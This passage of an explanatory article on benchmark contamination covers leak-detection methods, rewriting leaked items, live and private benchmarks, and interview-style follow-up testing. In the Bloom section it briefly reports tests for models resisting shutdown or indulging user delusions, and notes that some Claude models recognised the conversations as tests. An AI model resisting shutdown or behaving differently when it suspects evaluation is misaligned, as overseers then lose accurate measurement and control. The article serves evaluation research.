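- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares the suspect items with similar items that the model hasn't seen. Zarzecki and colleagues used a benchmark's practice questions as the suspect items and its test questions for comparison. The method then flagged the practice questions of two benchmarks that the OLMo 2 models had not trained on, possibly because the two sets of questions differed in difficulty or style.
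- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** avoids the need for unseen items by training a small model to write imitations. A benchmark contains too little text to train that model well. The method got 12 of 32 results right with benchmark-sized samples and 23 of 32 when the imitations came from a model trained on far more text.
- **CoDeC** checks whether a model becomes less confident about an item after it sees another item from the same dataset. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, which introduced the method, says that it avoids the low recall and narrow assumptions of earlier methods entirely. But in the tests by Zarzecki and colleagues, it often gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it hadn't.

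On the OLMo 2 models, a method that always answered "not trained on" would have been right in 15 of 18 cases. The best of the three methods tested was right in 13, and it couldn't run on three of the other five because there were too few items. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace openness about training data.

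A method can also fail to find a leak simply because the benchmark is too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest leaked share c that a test can reliably detect:

smallest detectable c ≈ 2.49 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of items, and e measures how well the detection score separates seen items from unseen ones. The value of e is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. The constant 2.49 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real leak.

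If e is 0.5 and the benchmark has 400 items, the smallest detectable share is 2.49 / (0.5 × 20), or about 25%. An e of 0.5 is realistic, since it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. A leak of 10% would probably go unnoticed, and detecting it reliably would take about 2,500 items. These numbers are only a guide, because when Shihab and colleagues tested the formula on nine sets of real model scores, the sample sizes it recommended were unreliable in all nine. They also found that paraphrased items left a weaker trace than exact copies.

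Benchmark makers still run such checks, which are better than nothing. Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) took 100 samples from each of the three sources of *MultivationBench* and compared a model's performance on the original and paraphrased text. Paraphrasing lowered performance by 0.07 and 0.03 on two sources and raised it by 0.06 on the third, so they rated the risk of contamination as low. They acknowledge that nobody can fully rule it out without access to private training data.

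### Rewriting leaked items

A tester can rewrite a leaked benchmark without knowing which items leaked, by changing all of them. How much this helps depends on what the model has memorised. A paraphrase keeps the original answer, so a model that matches it to the original question can still give the memorised answer. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question makes a memorised letter useless, but a model that memorised the text of the correct option can still pick it. MMLU-CF, one of the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' survey, therefore also replaces some wrong options with "None of the other choices".

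Changing the numbers goes further because it changes the answer. GSM-Symbolic turns mathematics problems into templates and fills them with random values. A tester could likewise change the price of the bicycle hire from 30 euros to 45, which would detect a model that had memorised "30 euros" but not one that had memorised the shop's rule.

Programs are easy to rewrite because software can change their code without changing what they do. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, did this with CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions whose output a model must predict. They renamed variables, replaced constants with arithmetic expressions (5 became 7 − 2), turned "for" loops into "while" loops, and added conditions that are always true.

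To simulate a leak, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model, on CRUXEval for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Its score on the original benchmark roughly tripled. Its scores on the mutated versions rose less, and fine-tuning made almost no difference on the version that combined new loops, new constants and random variable names. The mutations therefore removed most of the benefit of the leak, at least for this small model. A larger model might more easily recognize the original problems despite the changes.

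The mutations also made the test harder for models that Guan and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned on it. DeepSeek V3 fell from 65.8% on the original to 45.9% on the same combined version, and GPT-4o mini fell from 53.6% to 31.3%. Some of that drop could come from earlier leakage, but replacing plain numbers with arithmetic makes more work for any model. The scores also cover different items, since only 306 of the 800 programs contain a "for" loop that could be swapped. Chen and colleagues list stable difficulty among their criteria for rewritten benchmarks because without it, a tester can't tell whether a lower score means the model had memorised the original or the new version is harder.

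*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting more systematically, with two criteria. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and rewritten versions. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after it trains on the originals.

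Both criteria compare results question by question because average accuracy can stay the same while individual results change. Suppose a clean model takes a five-question benchmark and answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly in the original version, and questions 1, 4 and 5 correctly in the rewritten one. Its accuracy is 60% both times, but only question 1 has the same result, so fidelity is 0.2.

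Sun and colleagues applied 20 rewriting strategies to five benchmarks and used ten models with 3 to 34 billion weights. They contaminated each model in two ways. The mild version mixed the benchmark with 20,000 other examples and trained for one epoch, while the intensive version trained on the benchmark alone for three. The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are typical:

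| Rewriting of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question that asks for analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Small changes to the questions kept the test the same but barely reduced the effect of the leak. Large changes reduced it more, but a model that had not seen the benchmark then got a different result on about a third of the questions. None of the 16 strategies meant to preserve a question's meaning had significantly higher resistance on every benchmark than leaving the questions unchanged. Translation into Chinese, for instance, raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 on a benchmark about fictional people and places but had no effect on MMLU.

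Some rewrites also broke the questions. One added a reference to the United States to the question "At what age can you vote?", which made the original answer wrong. Another rewriting strategy turned a question about the products of a chemical reaction into one that compared several reactions.

These findings have limits. Sun and colleagues chose models that had passed three detection tests, including Min-K% Prob, so some of the "clean" models may have been contaminated. None of the 20 strategies changed the numbers in a problem, although doing so removed the benefit of leaked items in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment. A new question with low fidelity can still be good, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but someone has to check it by hand, and its results aren't comparable with the old ones.

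### Publishing a benchmark that models can't train on

Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that benchmark makers publish the numbers a model computes when it reads a question, instead of the question's text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. The model can continue a text using only this store (the KV cache) and the last token's hidden state, the output of the second-to-last layer. But standard training needs the tokens themselves, because the model learns by predicting them.

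A benchmark maker would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the cache, the hidden state and the answer in plain text. A tester would convert the numbers into the format of the model under test, load them and let the model write its answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues set three requirements:

- **Irreversibility:** recovering the question from the numbers must be impractical.
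- **Equivalence:** the model must answer much as it would if it had read the text.
- **Interoperability:** testers must be able to convert the numbers for other models.

The support for this is indirect. In earlier experiments, researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance, which suggests conversion between models is possible. But Al-Lawati and colleagues haven't tested the full scheme on a benchmark. They estimate that 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes for one 7-billion-weight model, or about 350 megabytes after heavy compression, so storage seems manageable.

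Irreversibility is the scheme's weakest point. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that recover text from a KV cache, although these are much less effective on many newer models. Equivalence also makes irreversibility harder to achieve, because if a model behaves as though it had been given the question as text, anyone with the file could ask it to repeat the question, and it might do so. The scheme would probably protect better against web crawlers, which collect text, than against a developer who wants to cheat.

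It also works poorly for interactive tests, as Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark maker can't compute the cache for a conversation in advance if the customer's next message depends on what the model says. In the bicycle-hire scenario, only the shop's rules and the customer's first message could be published this way.

### Uses for designers of new scenarios

Most detection methods are hard to apply to interactive tests because they need a fixed text to search for or score. However, a scenario's rules, hidden facts and instructions for the simulated user are fixed text. A designer can put a canary string in those files and search public training data for close matches to their text before using the scenario. Asking each model to complete the simulated user's instructions before a test also takes little effort. If a model can recite details such as that the chain snapped and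 that the customer rang at eleven, the designer should retire the scenario. The scenario may still have leaked even if the model can't recite them.

Rewriting is more useful for producing new cases than for correcting old scores. New scenarios don't need to match an old benchmark question by question, so low fidelity matters less, but the new answer must be correct and the difficulty must stay about the same. Software can check the answer if the refund follows from a rule. To check the difficulty, a designer can run both versions on a model whose training ended before the original scenario existed. If that model does equally well on both and a newer model does much worse on the rewritten one, leakage is a plausible explanation.

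Rewriting a scenario in this way only produces a new instance of a known task. A model that has learned the shop's refund policy from a leaked copy will do well on every customer the designer invents for that shop, so the designer has to write an entirely new scenario to test the model on an unfamiliar policy.

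## How are new test scenarios made?

Designers can take new scenarios from recent events, generate them with a program or a language model, have experts write them in private, or invent a world with its own facts. The methods differ in cost and in what a model could still have memorised.

### Recent events

A model can't have trained on something that happened after its training data ends. *LiveBench* (2024) describes an early benchmark that uses this fact by basing its questions on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and datasets. Every question has an objectively correct answer, so software can score responses without a judge model. The makers update the questions every month. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, reports that each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, which renews the whole benchmark roughly every six months.

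Under that schedule, a model may still be tested on questions it has trained on, because LiveBench publishes them. If a model's training data runs to the end of March and someone tests it at the end of May, only about a third of the questions are newer than the data, and the rest could have leaked into it.

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) applies the idea to web search, an interactive task in which each query determines which pages the model sees next. The paper first examines an older benchmark, BrowseComp, whose 1,266 questions are supposed to require long searches. Without a search tool, one model answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four attempts. Leakage is one possible reason. Another is that a model with broad knowledge can guess an answer and, when it has search, use it only to confirm the guess.

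To find out whether models were really searching, the researchers gave six of them a search engine with every page that supported the right answer removed. The average success rate was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the same models couldn't search. The remaining pages included decoys that looked relevant, which may explain some of the drop. But more than half of the models' queries started from something the model had come up with itself rather than from a page it had found.

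The researchers then built 335 new questions in five steps:

1. They collected events from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They dropped any event whose core facts someone could have worked out from information more than 90 days old.
2. They dropped famous events, because developers can add major news to a model within days through further training.
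3. They dropped facts that could still change, such as a film's total box-office takings.
4. Trained annotators wrote questions that take several steps to answer, with at least one clue from the past 90 days. The answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question itself.
5. Other annotators checked each answer and looked for alternatives, including ones that language models suggested. They discarded a question if older pages could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

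One question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026. Its severity score leads to an older flaw in an email marketing tool, and the model has to give the year of that flaw. The flaw dates from 2020, but the model needs the 2026 clue to identify it.

Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave questions from both benchmarks to people who hadn't written any of them. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. This is good evidence that the models' prior knowledge, from leaked questions or otherwise, had raised their scores on BrowseComp.

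The evidence on rankings is weaker. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a rank correlation of 0.74 with BrowseComp, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version. It concludes that rankings on fixed benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. But the same three models lead both BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp, and much of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.77 for all eleven models and 0.92 without DeepSeek v3.2.

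LiveBrowseComp will also become outdated, because anyone can download its questions and developers can train newer models on the facts behind them. Replacing the questions takes a lot of work. Checking the difficulty of the 335 questions that were kept took about 500 hours of work, if three people each spent the full half hour on every question.

### Conversations from sports commentary

Sports commentary is an easier source of recent material, because every game produces a detailed record that software can read. *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turned 120 basketball and ice hockey games into conversations that average 33 turns.

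Each conversation follows one game. The model receives the play-by-play text in instalments, five per quarter or period, and keeps track of the score. Between instalments, it answers questions about the game so far. For example, it must say who scored the most points between 11:29 and 7:28 on the clock in the first quarter, which team would have led without that player's points, and by how much. Software finds the relevant plays and works out the answer, and the researchers check samples by hand. A judge model then scores each reply against a checklist. The best models scored around 70 out of 100.

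A model may know who won a famous game, but it's unlikely to have memorised what the score would have been without one player's points over four minutes. Yang and colleagues designed the benchmark to test long conversations, not to prevent leakage, and they have published the data. The same steps would work on new games, but some conversations also include unrelated mathematics problems to test whether a model can switch tasks. Those problems would still be old, because they come from MathQA, a public collection from 2019.

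The researchers call these conversations interactive because the model has to respond at every turn. Under Xuan and colleagues' stricter definition, the conversations are scripted because the model's responses don't change the game or the next question.

### Scenarios from a program

A program can produce new problems on demand. *DyVal* (2023), an early example, generates reasoning problems from graphs. A small version for the bicycle shop would start with a graph in which some points hold numbers and others combine them. The program might set the price of a bicycle at 30 euros a day and a helmet at 6, add them to get 36, and multiply by 3 days to get 108. It then turns each point into a sentence and can shuffle the sentences, so that the model has to work out which quantities depend on which. Adding layers to the graph makes the problem harder.

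The program computes the answer as it builds each problem, so nobody has to check the answers by hand. If the two prices and the number of days can each take 100 values, this graph yields a million problems, so memorising a few thousand answers would hardly help.

But these are all new instances of a known task. A developer can use the same program to produce training data, and DyVal fine-tunes models on such data. After that training, a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles any other kind of problem. Programs can also set up interactive tests, as the instance generators do in clembench, a collection of dialogue games.

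### Scenarios from a language model

A program that generates scenarios varies only what its programmer made variable, while a language model can invent whole new settings but can also get the answers to its own scenarios wrong.

In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) reduce that risk by starting from the solution. A model reads a textbook chapter, writes a solution as a graph of steps, and then writes a multiple-choice question that requires those steps. A second model, from a different company, checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Experts worked through a random tenth of the questions and found wrong answers for 3% of the machine learning questions they checked and none of the finance questions. Islam and colleagues cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for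 MMLU, two well-known benchmarks. Testers can generate new questions if the old ones leak, although a model trained on the textbook will still have an advantage.

Many interactive scenarios have no single right answer to check. Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, generates conversations to measure how often a model behaves in a particular way. Anthropic wanted a faster way to make such tests because they take a long time to develop and then go out of date when they get into training data or models become too capable for them.

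Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a process that begins with a "seed", a file in which the tester describes the behaviour and sets options such as the length of the conversation. Suppose the tester wants to know how often a model pays refunds to pushy customers without checking their stories. Bloom then goes through four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the seed, along with any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might show up.
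2. Ideation: the model invents scenarios that could bring out the behaviour, such as a man who insists that his hired ski boots leaked. It specifies the situation, the simulated user, the tested model's instructions and the tools.
3. Rollout: a model plays the customer and makes up the tool results, adapting to what the tested model does. The conversation stops when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
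4. Judgment: a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or higher. Gupta and colleagues measured it for 16 models and four behaviours, including resistance to shutdown and going along with a user's delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, 19,200 in all. Developing the four tests took only a few days.

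To check that Bloom detects what it should, the researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten behaviours. It did not for self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and the scores from Claude Opus 4.1, their main judge, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their own. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and they had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to that model's mistakes.

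Bloom's scenarios differ from run to run even with the same seed, which makes them harder to memorise but also harder to compare. The results also depend on which model runs the conversations. With GPT-5 in that role, models instructed to grow more cheerful scored only about 1 point above ordinary ones, compared with about 6 points when other models ran the conversations.

A generated scenario isn't necessarily unseen, either, because a language model may reproduce something close to a scenario it has read. Many of the scenarios in a set can also be variations on each other. At a diversity setting of 0.2, for example, 50 conversations contain only ten separate scenarios, each with four variations. Several newer Claude models also repeatedly recognised the conversations as tests, and Gupta and colleagues warn that this could get worse if Bloom's output ends up in training data.

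They advise against using Bloom where success depends on an objective fact, such as whether code works or a task is really complete. Bloom could measure how readily a model gives in to the man with the ski boots, but checking that the right sum reached the right account would require a working set of accounts.

### Private question banks

Experts can also write or select questions and keep them secret. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a bank of more than 220,000 questions from Chinese university exams. Annotators with graduate training approved 78,009 original questions, and a language model generated more from them, for example by turning a four-option multiple-choice question into four fill-in-the-blank questions. For each test, software draws 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten subjects, and sends them without the answers to the model being tested. The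 researchers tested nearly 60 models this way over 30 months.

Draws of questions can differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues report each score as a percentage of the best model's, but they divide all the published scores by the same number, 93.67, which can't correct for an easy or hard draw. Their resampling test is more reassuring, because the models stayed in the same order in every draw of 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 questions.

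Secrecy stops developers from training on the bank, but the exams are older than the bank, so some questions may already have been online. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this with a replay test, in which models fill in text missing from a question. They gave each model three attempts at each of 1,000 questions, and did the same for two public benchmarks, AGIEval and C-Eval. Six models restored an average of 82 questions from the private bank, 109 from C-Eval, 85 from the English part of AGIEval, and 124 from its Chinese part.

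Zhang and colleagues conclude that the public benchmarks have leaked badly and that their own bank resists contamination, but the results for individual models are more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 179 questions each from the private bank and the English part of AGIEval, while o3-mini restored more from the private bank than from any public set. Exam questions also contain stock phrases that a model can guess, so it may restore a question it hasn't memorised.

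LLMEval-Fair also reports rank correlations of 0.657 to 0.714 with the public benchmarks, and attributes the differences in ranking to contamination. But those correlations come from only six models, and with so few, even 0.714 isn't significantly different from zero (p = 0.11). The ranks printed in the paper for six models give different correlations, 0.60 for C-Eval and 0.89 for AGIEval.

Two tests can give different results because they measure different things, even if neither has leaked into a model's training data. LLMEval-Fair uses GPT-4o to score written answers as well as choices, while C-Eval is multiple choice. A model that explains well but chooses badly would therefore do better on LLMEval-Fair.

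If contamination were the explanation, the models that do unusually well on C-Eval should also be the ones that can restore its questions. Zhang and colleagues say they are, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro rank two places higher on C-Eval than on their own test. However, DeepSeek-V3 ranks two places lower on C-Eval than on their test, even though it restored more C-Eval questions than Doubao did (136 against 117). LiveBrowseComp's comparison with human searchers is better evidence than a change in rank, because it tests whether the new questions are harder.

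Zhang and colleagues have published the entire bank, which was previously private, so that others can use it. Any model trained since then could have seen the questions.

### Changed names and invented worlds

In an invented world, the facts are true only inside the scenario, so general knowledge can't supply them. The boatyard with its own price list and tide table is a mild example. A designer would make up the facts, put everything the model needs into the scenario, and then ask several models the test questions without showing them the scenario. If the models do better than chance, either they are using outside knowledge or the answers are easy to guess.

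*DialSim* (2024) comes close to this by altering existing fictional worlds. The model plays a character in *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* or *The Office*. During the script, other characters ask it unexpected questions, and it has a few seconds to answer from the earlier dialogue or reply "I don't know". The dialogue spans more than 1,300 scenes and 352,000 tokens.

These shows are famous, so a model could answer many questions from memory. To limit this, *DialSim* replaces the characters' names with new ones or swaps them. New names only remove a cue, whereas swapped names help to expose memorised answers. If Ross and Joey from *Friends* are swapped, for example, Joey is the palaeontologist in the altered script, and a model that relies on memory wrongly answers "Ross" when asked who the palaeontologist is. Neither change hides the plot, so a model that recognises an episode could work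 out who is who and still use what it remembers.

The dataset is free to download from *DialSim*'s repository, so developers could train on the altered scripts too. As with the sports commentary, the script continues the same way whatever the model answers.

Designers can invent a scenario's rules as well as its facts. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to discover how everything works, has its own requirements for how new each game must be.

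### Why do private benchmarks wear out too?

Keeping tests private may seem pointless in light of Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models because they all score close to its ceiling. The researchers took 60 text benchmarks and calculated a saturation index for each from the scores of its top five models:

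index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. If the difference is small compared with SE, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth-best was 98.2%. SE was 3.4 points, so R was about 0.30 and the index was 0.92.

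Akhtar and colleagues treat a saturation index of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation, which tended to be higher in older and smaller benchmarks. Whether the test data were public made no reliable difference.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so the formula treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 questions. With the usual formula, its standard error would be 0.7 points and its index only 0.14, which counts as low. When the researchers tried the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

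The comparison between public and private benchmarks is also weak, because only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The study also measured each benchmark's saturation only once, so it does not show how quickly they became saturated.

Still, the finding is plausible, because saturation and contamination are different problems, and keeping a test secret can prevent contamination but can't stop models from improving. If five models have all learned to handle refunds properly, they might all score 98% on a secret refund test, which is then saturated but not contaminated. If the test leaks to one of five weaker models, that model might score 90% while the others score 60%, and the test is contaminated but far from saturated.

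Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers also gradually tune their models to any format that stays the same, even if they never see the questions. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish the cause.

Replacing the questions doesn't guarantee that a test can separate the best models either. LiveBench had an index of 0.99, and its top five models scored around 79%, about one point apart. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation because the models were well short of a perfect score. The designer then needs harder questions or many more of them. If each model gets its own random draw of questions, it takes about 3,000 questions per model for a gap between 80% and 82% to exceed the usual margin of error.

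### The methods compared

As in the bicycle shop example, test scenarios have three degrees of novelty: a new instance of a known task, a new setting with new facts, and new rules.

| Method | Degree of novelty | What it blocks | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events (*LiveBrowseComp*) | New facts, known kind of task | Memorised answers and background knowledge of the key facts | When models train on later data |
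| Program (*DyVal*) | New instance | Memorised answers to particular problems | When developers train on the program's output |
| Language model (Gupta and colleagues) | New instance or new setting | Memorised replies to fixed prompts | When its scenarios enter training data or models recognise their style |
| Private bank (Zhang and colleagues) | Usually a new instance | Training on the bank | On publication, or earlier if a model's provider keeps the questions it receives |
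| Changed names (*DialSim*) | New instance, old plot | Answers that depend on remembered names | When models train on the altered text or see through the change |
| Invented world | New setting and facts, sometimes new rules | Knowledge of real-world facts | When a description of the world enters training data |

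## Does follow-up questioning expose memorised answers?

New scenarios take a lot of work to make, so some researchers keep an old benchmark question and ask the model follow-up questions about it. A model that has memorised "the full 30 euros" can answer the multiple-choice version of the bicycle-hire question, but it may do worse when the tester asks what the customer would have got if she had rung the next morning.

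### How KIEval works

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*, automated this kind of questioning with two additional language models: an interviewer that asks the questions and a judge that scores the replies. GPT-4 played both roles in their experiments. The test has five steps:

1. The tester draws questions from an existing benchmark and keeps only those that the interviewer and judge can answer correctly themselves.
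2. The tested model answers one of these questions.
3. The interviewer looks at the question and the model's answer, and asks about the knowledge behind it.
4. The model replies, and the judge rates the reply from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong), both overall and for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness.
5. The interviewer asks another question that takes the conversation so far into account, for up to five rounds. The judge can stop the conversation early if a reply is empty, off topic or made up, or if the model drops its role.

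The model's replies affect what it is asked next, so this is an interactive test even by the stricter definition. The score for a conversation is a weighted average of the ratings:

KIEval score = Σ sᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−i/n)

Here sᵢ is the rating in round i and n is the number of rounds. With five rounds, the weights are about 0.82, 0.67, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.37. A model with ratings of 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 scores 8.32 / 2.86, or about 2.91. The same ratings in reverse order give about 2.29, although the plain average is 2.6 in both cases. Yu and colleagues report the scores on a scale where 100 is perfect.

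These weights are a strange choice for a test of memorisation because they give a higher score to a model that starts well and then gets worse than to one that improves, even though the first model may have run out of memorised material. Yu and colleagues defend the weights by comparing KIEval's scores with human ratings of a sample of conversations. The correlation was 0.77 with the weights and 0.73 without them.

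### The contaminated models

To test how well KIEval handles leakage, Yu and colleagues deliberately contaminated some models. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first copy had no further training. The second copy's fine-tuning data also included the test questions and answers from ARC-Challenge, a set of about 1,170 science questions. The third copy was trained on those questions and answers in an extra round of pre-training before fine-tuning.

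| Version of Llama 2 7B | ARC-Challenge accuracy (%) | KIEval score | AUC of Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 52.8 | 66.3 | 0.53 |
| Leak in fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 | 0.54 |
| Leak in pre-training | 76.8 | 51.2 | 0.89 |
| Meta's own chat version | 57.8 | 77.9 | 0.55 |

Training on the test raised two models' accuracy by 17 and 24 points, but in conversation the same models scored 10 and 15 points lower than a copy that had not seen the test. Their conversations also tended to end earlier, because the models went off topic or kept repeating a wrong claim. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised answers from the test but gained no knowledge they could apply elsewhere.

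The last column shows how well Min-K% Prob, which detects leaks from a text's least likely words, distinguished the leaked test questions from ARC's practice questions. It worked well when the questions leaked during pre-training but was barely better than guessing when they leaked during fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning trains a model only to produce the short answer, so the probability it assigns to the question's wording stays about the same.

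In a second experiment, the researchers trained an uncontaminated chat model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks that a judge model scores out of 10, together with GPT-4's answers. The chat model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75, while its ARC-Challenge accuracy hardly changed and its KIEval score fell from 62.6 to 57.5. Using a judge model therefore doesn't protect a benchmark with fixed prompts from contamination.

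The fall in the KIEval score is harder to interpret. The clean model scored 62.6 in this experiment and 66.3 in the first, although the paper describes the two models in the same way. If they came from two runs of the same training, KIEval scores can differ by almost 4 points without any leak.

### Memorisation or damage?

If a leak only added memorised answers, the contaminated models should have done about as well as the clean copy in the follow-up rounds. They did much worse, so the extra training must have changed something else.

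The most likely explanation is that training on the leaked data damaged the models. Yu and colleagues measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on the text of ARC's practice questions, which had not leaked. The loss was 3.12 for the clean copy, 4.05 for the model with the leak in fine-tuning and 3.88 for the one with the leak in pre-training. Both contaminated models had therefore become worse at predicting ordinary science questions.

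The judge's ratings also fit this explanation. The model with the leak in pre-training lost 11 points on accuracy, 19 on relevance and 22 on conciseness, so it had become worse at conversation in general. Accuracy should have fallen most if the main problem were answers memorised without understanding.

The experiment didn't include a fourth copy trained in the same way on ARC's practice questions, which would have helped to settle whether the leak caused the fall in KIEval score. If this copy's score had also fallen, the leak could not have been the cause.

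Models also differ in conversational skill for reasons unrelated to leakage. Meta's own chat version beat the clean copy by 12 points on KIEval but by only 5 on ARC-Challenge. It is therefore risky to treat high accuracy and a low KIEval score as a sign of contamination, as Yu and colleagues tentatively do with Yi-6B, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI. On the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval, Yi-6B had higher accuracy than GPT-3.5 (71.5% to 50.8%) but a much lower KIEval score (55.6 to 83.3). A leak would explain this, but so would a good grasp of the exam material combined with poor skill at explaining it.

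The result also seems unlikely to apply to today's models. ARC dates from 2018, and the follow-up questions are about science that any large model has read about many times. GPT-3.5 already scored 95.5 on KIEval's ARC-Challenge conversations. A stronger model would probably do well in them whether or not it had memorised the original questions, so its KIEval score wouldn't reveal a leak. The score would still be useful evidence that the model knows the subject, provided the judge is reliable.

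### Changing the question before the interview

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) alter the benchmark question before the conversation starts. Their interviewer, usually GPT-4o, then gives feedback on wrong answers without revealing the right one, and the model being tested tries again. Finally, the interviewer asks follow-up questions, such as how the model worked out a particular number.

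GPT-4o solved 55% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. When the problems were altered, it solved 44% at the first attempt and 64% after two rounds of feedback. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 16%, 8% and 35%. The drop at the first attempt doesn't necessarily indicate leakage, because the altered problems may be harder and the interviewer grades the reasoning as well as the answer.

Kim and colleagues' contamination experiment includes the kind of control that KIEval's lacked. They fine-tuned seven versions of each of two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr-7B. For each model, they trained one version on MATH's practice problems, one on problems from another collection, and one on both. They trained the other four on MATH's test problems, alone or mixed with other data.

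| Model | Original problems solved | Altered problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, three clean versions | 7–10% | 5–6% |
| OLMoE, four contaminated versions | 56–84% | 8–15% |
| Zephyr-7B, three clean versions | 6–10% | 1–4% |
| Zephyr-7B, four contaminated versions | 19–64% | 8–17% |

Altering the problems removed most of the benefit of the leak, but every contaminated version still beat every clean version of the same model. Training on the test problems may have taught the models some useful mathematics, or the altered problems may have been similar enough to the originals for memorised solutions to help.

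However, the alteration produced this result before the interviewer gave any feedback or asked a follow-up question. The experiment is good evidence for changing the questions, which the makers of a static benchmark can also do, but it doesn't test whether the rest of the interview gives extra protection.

Kim and colleagues measured follow-up accuracy for six models. GPT-4o answered 99% of the follow-ups correctly when it had solved the original problem and 17% when it had not. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 89% and 7%. On these mathematics problems, success on the follow-ups mostly matched success on the original problem. Follow-ups would reveal more about leakage if a model solved a problem and then couldn't explain the solution, but nobody had deliberately contaminated these six models.

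A tester can also change the question during the conversation. After the model awards the customer her 30 euros, the tester asks it to suppose that she rang the next morning. The correct award is now zero, which software can check without a judge model. A model that still awards 30 euros may have memorised the answer or misapplied the rule. Putting the same follow-up to a model whose training ended before the question existed would help distinguish these explanations.

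### Hints on programming tasks

An interviewer can also help a model that is stuck. Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, presented at a 2026 conference, do this with 55 programming tasks from a benchmark called DevAI. Each task has several requirements, and some depend on others. A requirement counts only if the program meets it and all its prerequisites:

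score = (1/m) · Σ g(rⱼ) · I(rⱼ)

Here m is the number of requirements, g(rⱼ) is 1 if the program meets requirement rⱼ, and I(rⱼ) is 1 if it also meets every prerequisite of rⱼ. Both are otherwise 0.

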